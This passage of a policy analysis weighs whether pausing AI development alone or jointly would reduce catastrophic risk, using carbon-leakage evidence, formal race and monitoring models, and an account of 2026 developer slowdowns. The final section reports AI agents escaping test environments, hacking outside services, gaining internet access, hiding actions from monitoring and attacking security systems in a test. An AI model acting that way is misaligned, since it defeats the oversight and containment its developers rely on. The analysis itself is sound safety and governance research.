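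The condition also depends on risk being proportional to the amount of work, which is reasonable for pollution but doubtful for AI. A single project that built an uncontrollable system could cause the whole catastrophe by itself. So a pause that moved very little work could still do harm if that work went to the most reckless developer.

### How much carbon leaks?

Nobody has measured s or k for an AI pause. The best-measured case of activity moving away from a rule is carbon leakage, in which emissions rise outside a region because a climate policy restricts them inside it. *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* distinguishes output leakage from carbon leakage. Output leakage is the rise in production elsewhere divided by the fall in production where the policy applies, which corresponds to s. Carbon leakage is the same ratio for emissions, so it also depends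 on how dirty the foreign factories are. It corresponds to s × k, and a rate above 100 percent means the policy increased global emissions.

Most estimates of leakage come from economic models that simulate a policy before it starts. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent, far below the break-even point. A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme fell too, for instance because clean technology spread.

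Leakage depends heavily on how much of the world a rule covers. Chen and colleagues found that estimated leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for every additional tenth of global emissions that a scheme covered. In one of the studies they cite, leakage through foreign competition fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cites a model estimate of 10.5 percent for leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, which covered most industrialised countries. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimates leakage of about 70 percent for a carbon tax in Denmark alone.

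A few estimates of leakage exceed 100 percent. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, modelled energy-intensive industries as a few large companies whose average costs fall as they grow, so once some production moves, more follows. Leakage in the model reached 130 percent under some market structures. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of American electricity that found direct leakage of 42 percent. According to the study, rising coal exports and gas production might push the total above 100 percent.

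Researchers who study the effects of real schemes have found a different pattern. Chen and colleagues pooled three such studies of international trade and found no statistically significant leakage. Four studies of investment did find leakage, as companies put new money into places without a scheme. In China's pilot schemes this happened within about four years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. The trade result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Europe gave vulnerable industries free permits during most of the years studied, so they had little reason to move. Caron (2022) reviewed both kinds of research and found no clear conclusion about the size of the problem.

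A climate rule can also do harm without raising emissions. In *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) studied the American cement industry, where a few companies have market power and foreign producers can replace domestic supply. They found that making companies pay the full social cost of their emissions could leave society worse off, because it strengthened the domestic companies' market power and imports offset some of the cuts. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* contrasts this finding with a 1984 argument by Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann that the gains from pricing pollution probably far exceed the losses from weak competition.

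### Why AI could leak more or less than carbon

AI work is easier to move than a steel mill in some respects. Researchers can emigrate, a company can copy model weights in hours, and customers can use a foreign model over the internet without shipping costs. Chen and colleagues report that investment leakage is stronger in industries that can relocate easily and need less capital. But large training runs need a great deal of capital. To take over the work, a foreign developer would need tens of thousands of advanced chips and a building with enough power, which could take years to assemble.

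When a carbon policy reduces demand for coal and gas, their world price falls and other countries burn more. An American pause on training would likewise reduce demand for AI chips, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to sell the surplus abroad. Without export controls, the pause could give foreign developers hardware they had lacked. The export ban in the data centre moratorium addresses this problem.

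Diffusion works in the opposite direction. If the loss of ideas slowed developers abroad more than the extra chips and staff sped them up, development abroad would fall and s would be negative. Also, most of the leading developers are American, so a national pause would cover a much larger share of the frontier than Denmark's share of the world's emissions.

Leakage can also happen within a country. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which the size thresholds of emissions schemes pushed business towards smaller, dirtier companies that the rules did not cover. A compute threshold could similarly send customers, investors and researchers to developers just below it. Those developers would have weaker models, which would lower k, but they might also have less security and fewer safety staff, which would raise k.

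The biggest difference is that k is measurable for carbon but largely unknown for AI. Engineers can compare the emissions from a tonne of steel in two countries, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. There is no comparable unit for the danger of a training run. A follower repeating what the leader did a year ago might add very little risk, whereas a secret military programme with poor safeguards might add many times more than the work it replaced. Two people could agree that a fifth of the work would move and still disagree about whether the pause was worthwhile, because one thinks k is 2 and the other thinks it is 10.

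### The case for starting with an imperfect rule

In his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps, an approach now called incrementalism. He argued that officials cannot list every goal, rank them all and compare every possible policy, so they do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy, try one, and correct it when it disappoints. People who disagree about goals can still agree on a step, and a small mistake is easier to reverse than a large one. On this view, waiting for a complete pause would mean betting on an untested design.

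Another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied in 1964 that small steps work only when existing policy is roughly satisfactory and when both the problem and the means of dealing with it change slowly. AI meets these conditions poorly. Trial and error also requires people to survive each error, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to amend the law. Small steps suit the parts of a pause that can fail safely, such as inspections and reporting, much better than they suit the decision about how dangerous a model is allowed to become.

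Regulators can also learn from an imperfect rule how to write a better one. When the European Union started its emissions trading scheme in 2005, governments issued more permits than companies needed, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero. The first phase did almost nothing to restrict pollution, but companies had to measure their emissions and have independent verifiers check them. The European Commission used the results to set tighter caps for the next phase.

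A partial AI pause could do the same for training compute. Inspectors would learn which records developers keep, how long it takes to check them, and how companies try to avoid a threshold. But this benefit depends on what the law requires. Reports under the data centre moratorium would leave out chips and training runs, so after several years the government might know little more about dangerous AI than it does today.

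Governments also need time to build an agency, which is a reason to start before the danger is clear. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The company had to show that the drug was safe but not that it worked. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe malformations in thousands of children abroad but in very few in the United States. The law had serious gaps, but it gave a trained reviewer the power to delay the drug. Congress could not have recruited and trained such reviewers after the first injuries became known.

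One success does not prove that agencies usually act in time, and a new AI department might approve everything companies sent it. Still, the example is a reason to build the regulator before relying on it. The Sanders and Casar bill reverses that order, so inexperienced staff would have to enforce the strictest rule.

### False reassurance and wasted effort

A weak rule does extra harm if people mistake it for a strong one. In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White described a similar problem with levees. Levees stop ordinary floods, so people build more houses behind them, and the rare flood that overtops a levee then destroys more than it would have if the levee had never been built. Similarly, a pause on large training runs could lead governments to neglect emergency planning, or companies to connect existing models to more critical systems, if they assumed the law had dealt with the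 danger.

How much caution people give up is uncertain. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to car safety rules by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out the lives saved. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect and concluded that safety equipment still saved lives overall. For an AI pause, the effect would depend partly on what officials claimed. If a governor called a company "certified safe" because it had passed the Illinois audit, that claim would create much more false confidence than the audit itself.

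Compliance can also take effort away from more useful safety work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers neglect the rest. A regulator can count reports and completed tests but cannot easily judge whether a researcher understands why a model deceives people. A company under legal pressure may therefore move its safety staff from open-ended research to the tests the law requires, even after those tests no longer reveal anything.

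How much safety research a rule displaces depends on what the rule requires. Detailed compulsory tests would displace more than publishing a safety plan does, because the few people who can run the tests well are often the ones who invent better tests. A pause on training could free some of these people, since nobody would be rushing them to approve the next release. But that would help only if the company gave them computing time and kept them on safety work, and a law that only stops training requires neither.

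## What do models of an AI race predict if one country pauses alone?

If the leading country stops developing AI and its rival does not, the danger could fall because the leader gains time to make its systems safer, or rise because a less careful rival catches up. Formal models of AI races differ on which effect is larger. The result depends mostly on when the leader slows down and on whether the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other.

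### Small leads and cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

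When the teams know each other's capability, the leader takes precautions only up to the point where the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the lead to 0.15 raises that chance to 85 percent, while keeping the lead at 0.3 and halving enmity to 0.5 lowers it to 40 percent.

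This model gives the simplest formal argument against pausing alone. A leader that pauses gives up part of its lead, and the winner of a closer race takes fewer precautions. But teams in the model choose their safety level only once and learn nothing by waiting, so it includes the harm from a smaller lead and leaves out the main benefit of a pause. If the pause lasted so long that the rival got far ahead, the wide gap would again produce a careful winner, but that winner would be the rival.

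Adding teams raises the danger when capabilities are public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A national pause would also stop the race among a country's own companies, a benefit that models with one developer per country leave out.

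Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when safety rules help. Developers who skip precautions work faster by a factor s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the prize is large, the effect of rules depends on p:

- Below 1 − 1/s, skipping precautions gives developers the best average result, and rules against it do harm.
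- Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), everyone would do better by being careful, but careless developers win and others copy them. Rules help.
- Above 1 − 1/(3s), developers are careful anyway, and rules change nothing.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, rules help when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. "Harm" here means lost benefits, with no increase in catastrophe. The model counts only the developers' own benefits and setbacks, so anyone who also counts danger to the public would want rules at lower levels of risk. Its rules bind every developer, so it is more useful for deciding whether to regulate a race at all than for judging a pause by one country.

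### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, models what happens if one country pauses alone. It follows a leading country and a follower through a period when progress accelerates because AI does more and more of the research. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the leader's danger falls in the last three months.

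The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so once the leader pauses, the follower gains less and less from it as the gap shrinks.

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and its own research continues at a constant speed,

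catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u = 3.9, the right-hand side is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2, so a six-month lead takes about 12 months to close. Each month before the halt, the follower makes one month's worth of the leader's progress, about 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Diffusion falls to 0.4 when half the gap is closed and to almost nothing just before the follower catches up, leaving only the 0.2 from research. The first half of the gap therefore takes just under four months to close, and the second half just over eight. If all the follower's progress came from its own research, it would not slow down and would close the gap in six months.

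The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project's estimates and solved for the value of u that fits both. For the same catch-up time, u would have to be 15.8 with a four-month lead and 1.4 with an eight-month lead. Nobody measured the diffusion directly. If a real follower relied more on its own research than these numbers imply, a leader that paused for a year would lose its lead well before the year ended.

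A leader that slows down without halting can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the fuller version of the model, where compute and research productivity grow, the leader could do this by using about 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But if the leader moved that slowly, the follower could get so close that the leader would have no time to react to a surprise.

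### An early halt and a late slowdown

Gan then calculates the chance of a global catastrophe over the whole period if the follower races and the leader adopts different policies. The last column gives the results without the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries run to completion |
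|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month halt, with the freed compute used for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month halt, with all compute used for customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research restricted to older models | 87% | 97% |

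The halt with safety research comes at the start of the period, when models are still fairly weak. The leader moves half of its compute from capability research to safety, and what it learns lowers the danger at every later stage. The follower catches up, but only while capabilities are low and not very dangerous. The leader then restarts with about four times as much compute as it had before, pulls ahead and finishes first. It has no margin for error, because the halt ends just as the follower catches up.

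Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. A halt that gives all the compute to customers lowers the risk by only 9 percentage points, compared with 51 for the halt that funds safety research. A law that stopped training without requiring any safety work could easily reduce the risk by closer to 9 points.

The AI Futures Project's pacing measures include a risk ceiling and a restriction to older models (the model-lag rule). Under a risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to stay below a set level of risk, such as Gan's example of 1 percent a month. If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the model-lag rule would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the model-lag rule raises it to 87 percent.

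The two rules backfire because they slow the leader late, when models are most capable. The leader spends more time at dangerous capability levels, and the follower has time to reach them too. Under the ceiling, the leader's models account for 49 percentage points of catastrophe risk, down from 67 in the full-speed race. The risk from the follower's models rises from 13 points to 47, because the follower never slows down and its safety knowledge grows at only half the leader's full-speed rate.

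These results partly support the surgical pause that Alexander described. In this model, the leader should stop at the beginning of the fast period, before its dangerous last months. The best time to stop also depends on how fast AI develops. If the fast period lasts 36 months, the best halt starts almost 15 months in and leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 percent for racing. The model does not cover pauses that begin before AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and a pause at today's thresholds might begin that early.

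### If finishing first does not end the danger

For the first-arrival results, Gan assumes that the winner can neutralise the other country's AI, for example through a defensive intervention. This is a strong assumption, because the winner would have to disable a rival government's AI programme or make it harmless very soon after winning, preferably without a war.

If the race continues until both countries finish, the halt with safety research still lowers the danger, but by only 5 percentage points. The risk ceiling leaves the danger about the same, and the model-lag rule lowers it slightly, from 99 to 97 percent. In the paper, the large benefit of an early halt and the harm from domestic safety rules therefore both depend on the race ending when the first country finishes.

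The lowest risk in that column comes from going very slowly throughout. A leader that uses 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research takes about 47 months to finish, and the follower catches up at the end, so the choice of rule makes no difference. The extra time also lets the follower learn more about safety.

Making the follower safer would help more than any of the leader's own policies. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, a 12-month halt would leave a 62 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 94 percent. If the follower instead adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance would be 47 percent. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research, although some of that research might also help the follower build more capable models.

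All these percentages illustrate a scenario and, as Gan says, are not estimates. Gan took the length of the period, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and assumed other values, such as the follower's slower safety learning. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a single author, who disclosed using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. The mechanism behind the late-slowdown result is easy to follow and plausible without the exact figures, but the claim that a year's halt removes almost two thirds of the risk is much less secure.

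### Would a government choose to pause?

A pause that lowers global risk might still look bad to the government considering it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the usual pessimistic argument into one equation, which defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's. The definition has no term for catastrophe, so a country that slows down while its rival races automatically becomes less secure. The paper justifies this definition by arguing that governments see defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a distant one. The equation is therefore of little use for understanding a government that takes loss of control seriously.

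*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two countries racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, with the risk of a disaster that would ruin both whoever caused it. It finds that making the disaster worse does not deter either country. If its rival is going to deploy AI anyway, a country faces the same potential loss whether or not it deploys too, so the loss does not affect its decision. A larger potential disaster only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which countries deploy although they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

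These results depend on the rival deploying regardless. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which countries choose before the race has started. In their model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits. In this model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until the follower catches up.

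The result depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, they may both keep racing or both keep holding back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an intermediate case in which the leader is at the edge of safety with a small lead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and both then race, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down is then a mistake, though it reduces the leader's earnings by only 1.5 percent. If the rival would stop racing after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down. The rival races until it catches up in both cases, so its racing before then does not prove that the leader's restraint has failed.

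Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to look before a self-interested government would pause. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A country that pauses and still wins later does so safely.

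The paper gives formulas for how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for each country to prefer pausing. The table applies them to a winner-takes-all race in which small differences in capability usually decide the outcome. The lead is 0.2 on the paper's scale, and racing helps a country as much as 0.15 of extra capability would.

| Country | Pauses if the rival pauses, when catastrophe costs at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when catastrophe costs at least |
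|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 times a safe win | 8.9 times |
| Leader | any cost | 1.4 times |
| Follower | 3.6 times | 16.4 times |

When neither country leads, and for a wide range of assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be, each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same and would otherwise race. When one country leads and a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is the outcome that opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

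The same formulas show that subversion is safer than a race. When the leader in the table pauses alone, its chance of losing rises from 12 to 38 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 percent. In this model a unilateral pause can never make catastrophe more likely, because a racing country is equally careless however close the race is. The paper therefore helps assess whether governments might want a moratorium, but it cannot test whether pausing alone would backfire. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about pausing alone because in their model the winner is less safe when its lead is smaller.

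Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now, and no journal has reviewed the paper. It cites rising concern among researchers, the public and governments since 2023 as evidence that self-interest may soon favour a moratorium. But the model depends on how much harm decision-makers expect. A president who calls AI takeover a hoax would expect very little harm from it, whatever researchers believed.

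### A shared pause and its deadline

If both countries pause, neither loses ground. Under the first-arrival assumption, Gan finds that a 12-month mutual pause with safety research leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, barely better than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But an agreement can make a longer pause possible, which lowers the chance to 7 percent at 24 months and 2.3 percent at 36 months. If both countries later run to completion, however, the chance is still 79 percent after a 24-month pause.

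A longer pause is harder to enforce because both countries keep adding compute. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would find one that began at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year into it.

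For the agreement to hold, monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate per month at which it would uncover a secret programme. Let T be the value to a country of cheating without a response, C the value of mutual restraint and R the value of an open race. If the other country has w months to respond, deterrence requires

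m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

If each unit of monitoring costs η, the country will pay for it only while

m ≤ (C − R) / η

In the example, T is 3.2, C is 2.5, R is 1.0 and η is 27. With 12 months to respond, the monitoring level m must be at least 0.032, which would catch about 32 percent of violations in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a country that is caught returns to the race and loses what it gained. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Neither country will pay for an m above 0.056. The required m rises as the response time shrinks, and it reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause. The pause could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if it cost twice as much.

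Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, since it assumes only that compute grows and the gap stays fixed. Shrinking response time is a bigger problem for closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day. At the baseline monitoring cost, those two countries could not reach an agreement.

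Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive defeat in this calculation. In the same simulation, a leader that ignored the violation and restarted on schedule would still finish first, at month 39.6. If governments cared only about who finishes first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

### Reciprocal triggers

A country worried about cheating could pause and threaten to resume if its rival breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a threat can sustain permanent restraint whenever both sides prefer restraint to racing, provided racing is not so dangerous that carrying out the threat would be irrational. In their version, any violation leads to a race that never ends. Real inspectors make mistakes, and a single false alarm could destroy the agreement, so a temporary or partial response would be safer.

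The leader's threat to join the race if the follower cheats also has to be believable. Greater danger from racing strengthens the case for a pause but makes this threat less believable. In Gan's example, governments perceive much less danger than the 80 percent that the simulation gives for a race. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

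Congress could make a national pause easier to pass by letting companies resume if an official certified that a foreign developer had reached a stated level of capability. Legislators who feared falling behind could then vote for the pause without accepting that risk indefinitely. But a president who disliked the law could use the same clause to end the pause on thin evidence. The clause would be harder to abuse if it required proof that a foreign model had passed a named test, rather than a general finding about national security.

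### Export controls and secrecy

A leader can gain time by slowing the follower, as the export clause in S. 4214 is meant to do. Gan estimates how much time this would add to a unilateral halt, again assuming the first arrival ends the danger.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Catastrophe after a 12-month halt | Catastrophe after the longest halt that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
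| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The two middle rows represent restrictions on hardware. These restrictions add less than two months because this follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader, and export controls on chips do not stop it from copying ideas. Protecting algorithms and model weights would help more. Gan does not account for the cost or feasibility of either measure, and halving diffusion could be very difficult while companies publish research, sell access to their models abroad and lose staff to competitors.

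The ranking could easily reverse. According to the catch-up formula, a 10 percent cut in diffusion and a 10 percent cut in own research each add about 0.6 months when the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, the cut in own research adds about 0.8 months and the cut in diffusion only 0.4, which would make chip controls the better choice. These models can't be used to decide which remedy deserves priority until someone measures how much a follower learns from the leader.

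Secrecy also has a drawback that the table does not show. A leader that stops its ideas from spreading may also keep its safety research from the follower. When both countries run to completion, sharing that research is one of the few measures that lower the risk substantially. To share it while keeping other work secret, laboratories would have to separate safety methods from methods that make models more capable, which is often hard.

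### Verification

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive because the cheater can build a lead before anyone responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances at half of full speed and a company can hide its work for six months, it gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR, inside AI companies could shorten this period.

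Such evaluators are easier to arrange among companies in one country than between governments with military data centres to protect. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, so it leaves out the military secrets a country might reveal to inspectors. The risk of exposing those secrets could prevent an agreement that looks feasible in the model.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1, and with capability and safety equally important, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability and 67 percent when both teams know both. These teams have no agreement to enforce, so they use the information only to decide how many precautions they can skip. Inspections therefore make most sense as part of an agreement, and publishing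 detailed measurements of each country's progress without one could intensify the race.

Even good verification may fail near the end of the race. Tan argues that it slows the race during development but becomes unstable once a final dash could win. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize, so that a dash gains less, but a government might doubt that a rival with overwhelming power would keep a promise to share.

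Inspectors could also check that both countries are doing the same amount of safety research. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's example the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Inspectors would have to look at what the computers are doing as well as count them.

Detection is useful only if a government can act on it quickly. In the example, the agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. Congress could take at least that long to repeal a pause, so a law meant to support an international agreement would need to authorise a response in advance.

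## When developers slowed down in 2026, did their rivals race ahead?

Several developers voluntarily slowed down in 2026 while their competitors kept releasing new AI systems, which gives a rough real-world check on the race models. Anthropic's chief executive thinks his company probably lost much of its lead because of one delay. But nothing the companies have published shows a rival speeding up because another had slowed down.

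### What stopped, and for how long

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. A second reason for caution was that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on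 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

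No incident prompted Anthropic's largest slowdown. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. It also paused some of its training environments, and Meta delayed a model.

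| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release of Mythos | Sale of other models | About four months | Whether the model was on sale |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own account |
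| OpenAI, about 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests using AI agents | 11 days | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models | No end date reported | Whether the model was on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of some newer models | Smaller-scale research; sale of existing models | At least six weeks | Release dates, but not training dates |

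Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a training run has stopped. The White House knew about Astra's delay because OpenAI volunteered the information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI ended its September pause by resuming frontier training on 1 October, but did not disclose this until 22 days later, on 23 October. That delay was twice as long as the pause.

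In a separate pilot review, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

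*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic did move something. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the disclosure gave outsiders some assurance that an essay by the chief executive could not provide.

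### What the companies did with the time

In Gan's simulation, a halt lowered the danger mainly when the leader used the freed compute for safety research. Both companies did some of this. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. This extra compute use is ongoing, and a less careful rival could avoid it. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments, and the company fixed them before restarting.

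UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Anthropic is also training sensitive models on isolated computers so that their weights are harder to steal. This should slow the spread of its progress to rivals, so the security work could protect Anthropic's lead even while the delay reduces it.

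The benefits are harder to measure. OpenAI ran a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never tried. OpenAI designed the test itself, and improvements in training explain some of the difference. Four weeks after publishing the result, OpenAI halted the release of Astra's successor because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

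### Did anyone speed up?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. The release is not evidence that Anthropic exploited the pause, because it could not have trained, tested and released a frontier model in two days and must have made the key decisions months earlier. For the same reason, a rival that responded to OpenAI's pause by starting a larger training run might not sell the resulting model until well into 2027.

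AI development was also accelerating everywhere, so rivals would probably have moved faster in late 2026 even if OpenAI had never paused. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Someone comparing Anthropic's output before and after OpenAI's pauses could mistake this speedup for a response to them. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know when each company started its training runs, how it divided its compute, and whether it changed either after learning of a rival's pause.

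The Mythos delay is the best evidence that a company loses ground by slowing down. Amodei wrote in October that by holding the model back, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record and had reason to stress its sacrifices. Even if he is right, rivals could have closed the gap by continuing at their existing speed. Under the break-even condition given earlier, only extra work caused by the pause counts as leakage. A smaller lead can still raise the danger if it makes the leader cut corners on safety afterwards, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

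Amodei calls the new six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay has much less effect on the speed of AI development. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at double last year's speed for the rest, it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as last year. The real figure would be higher, because its smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

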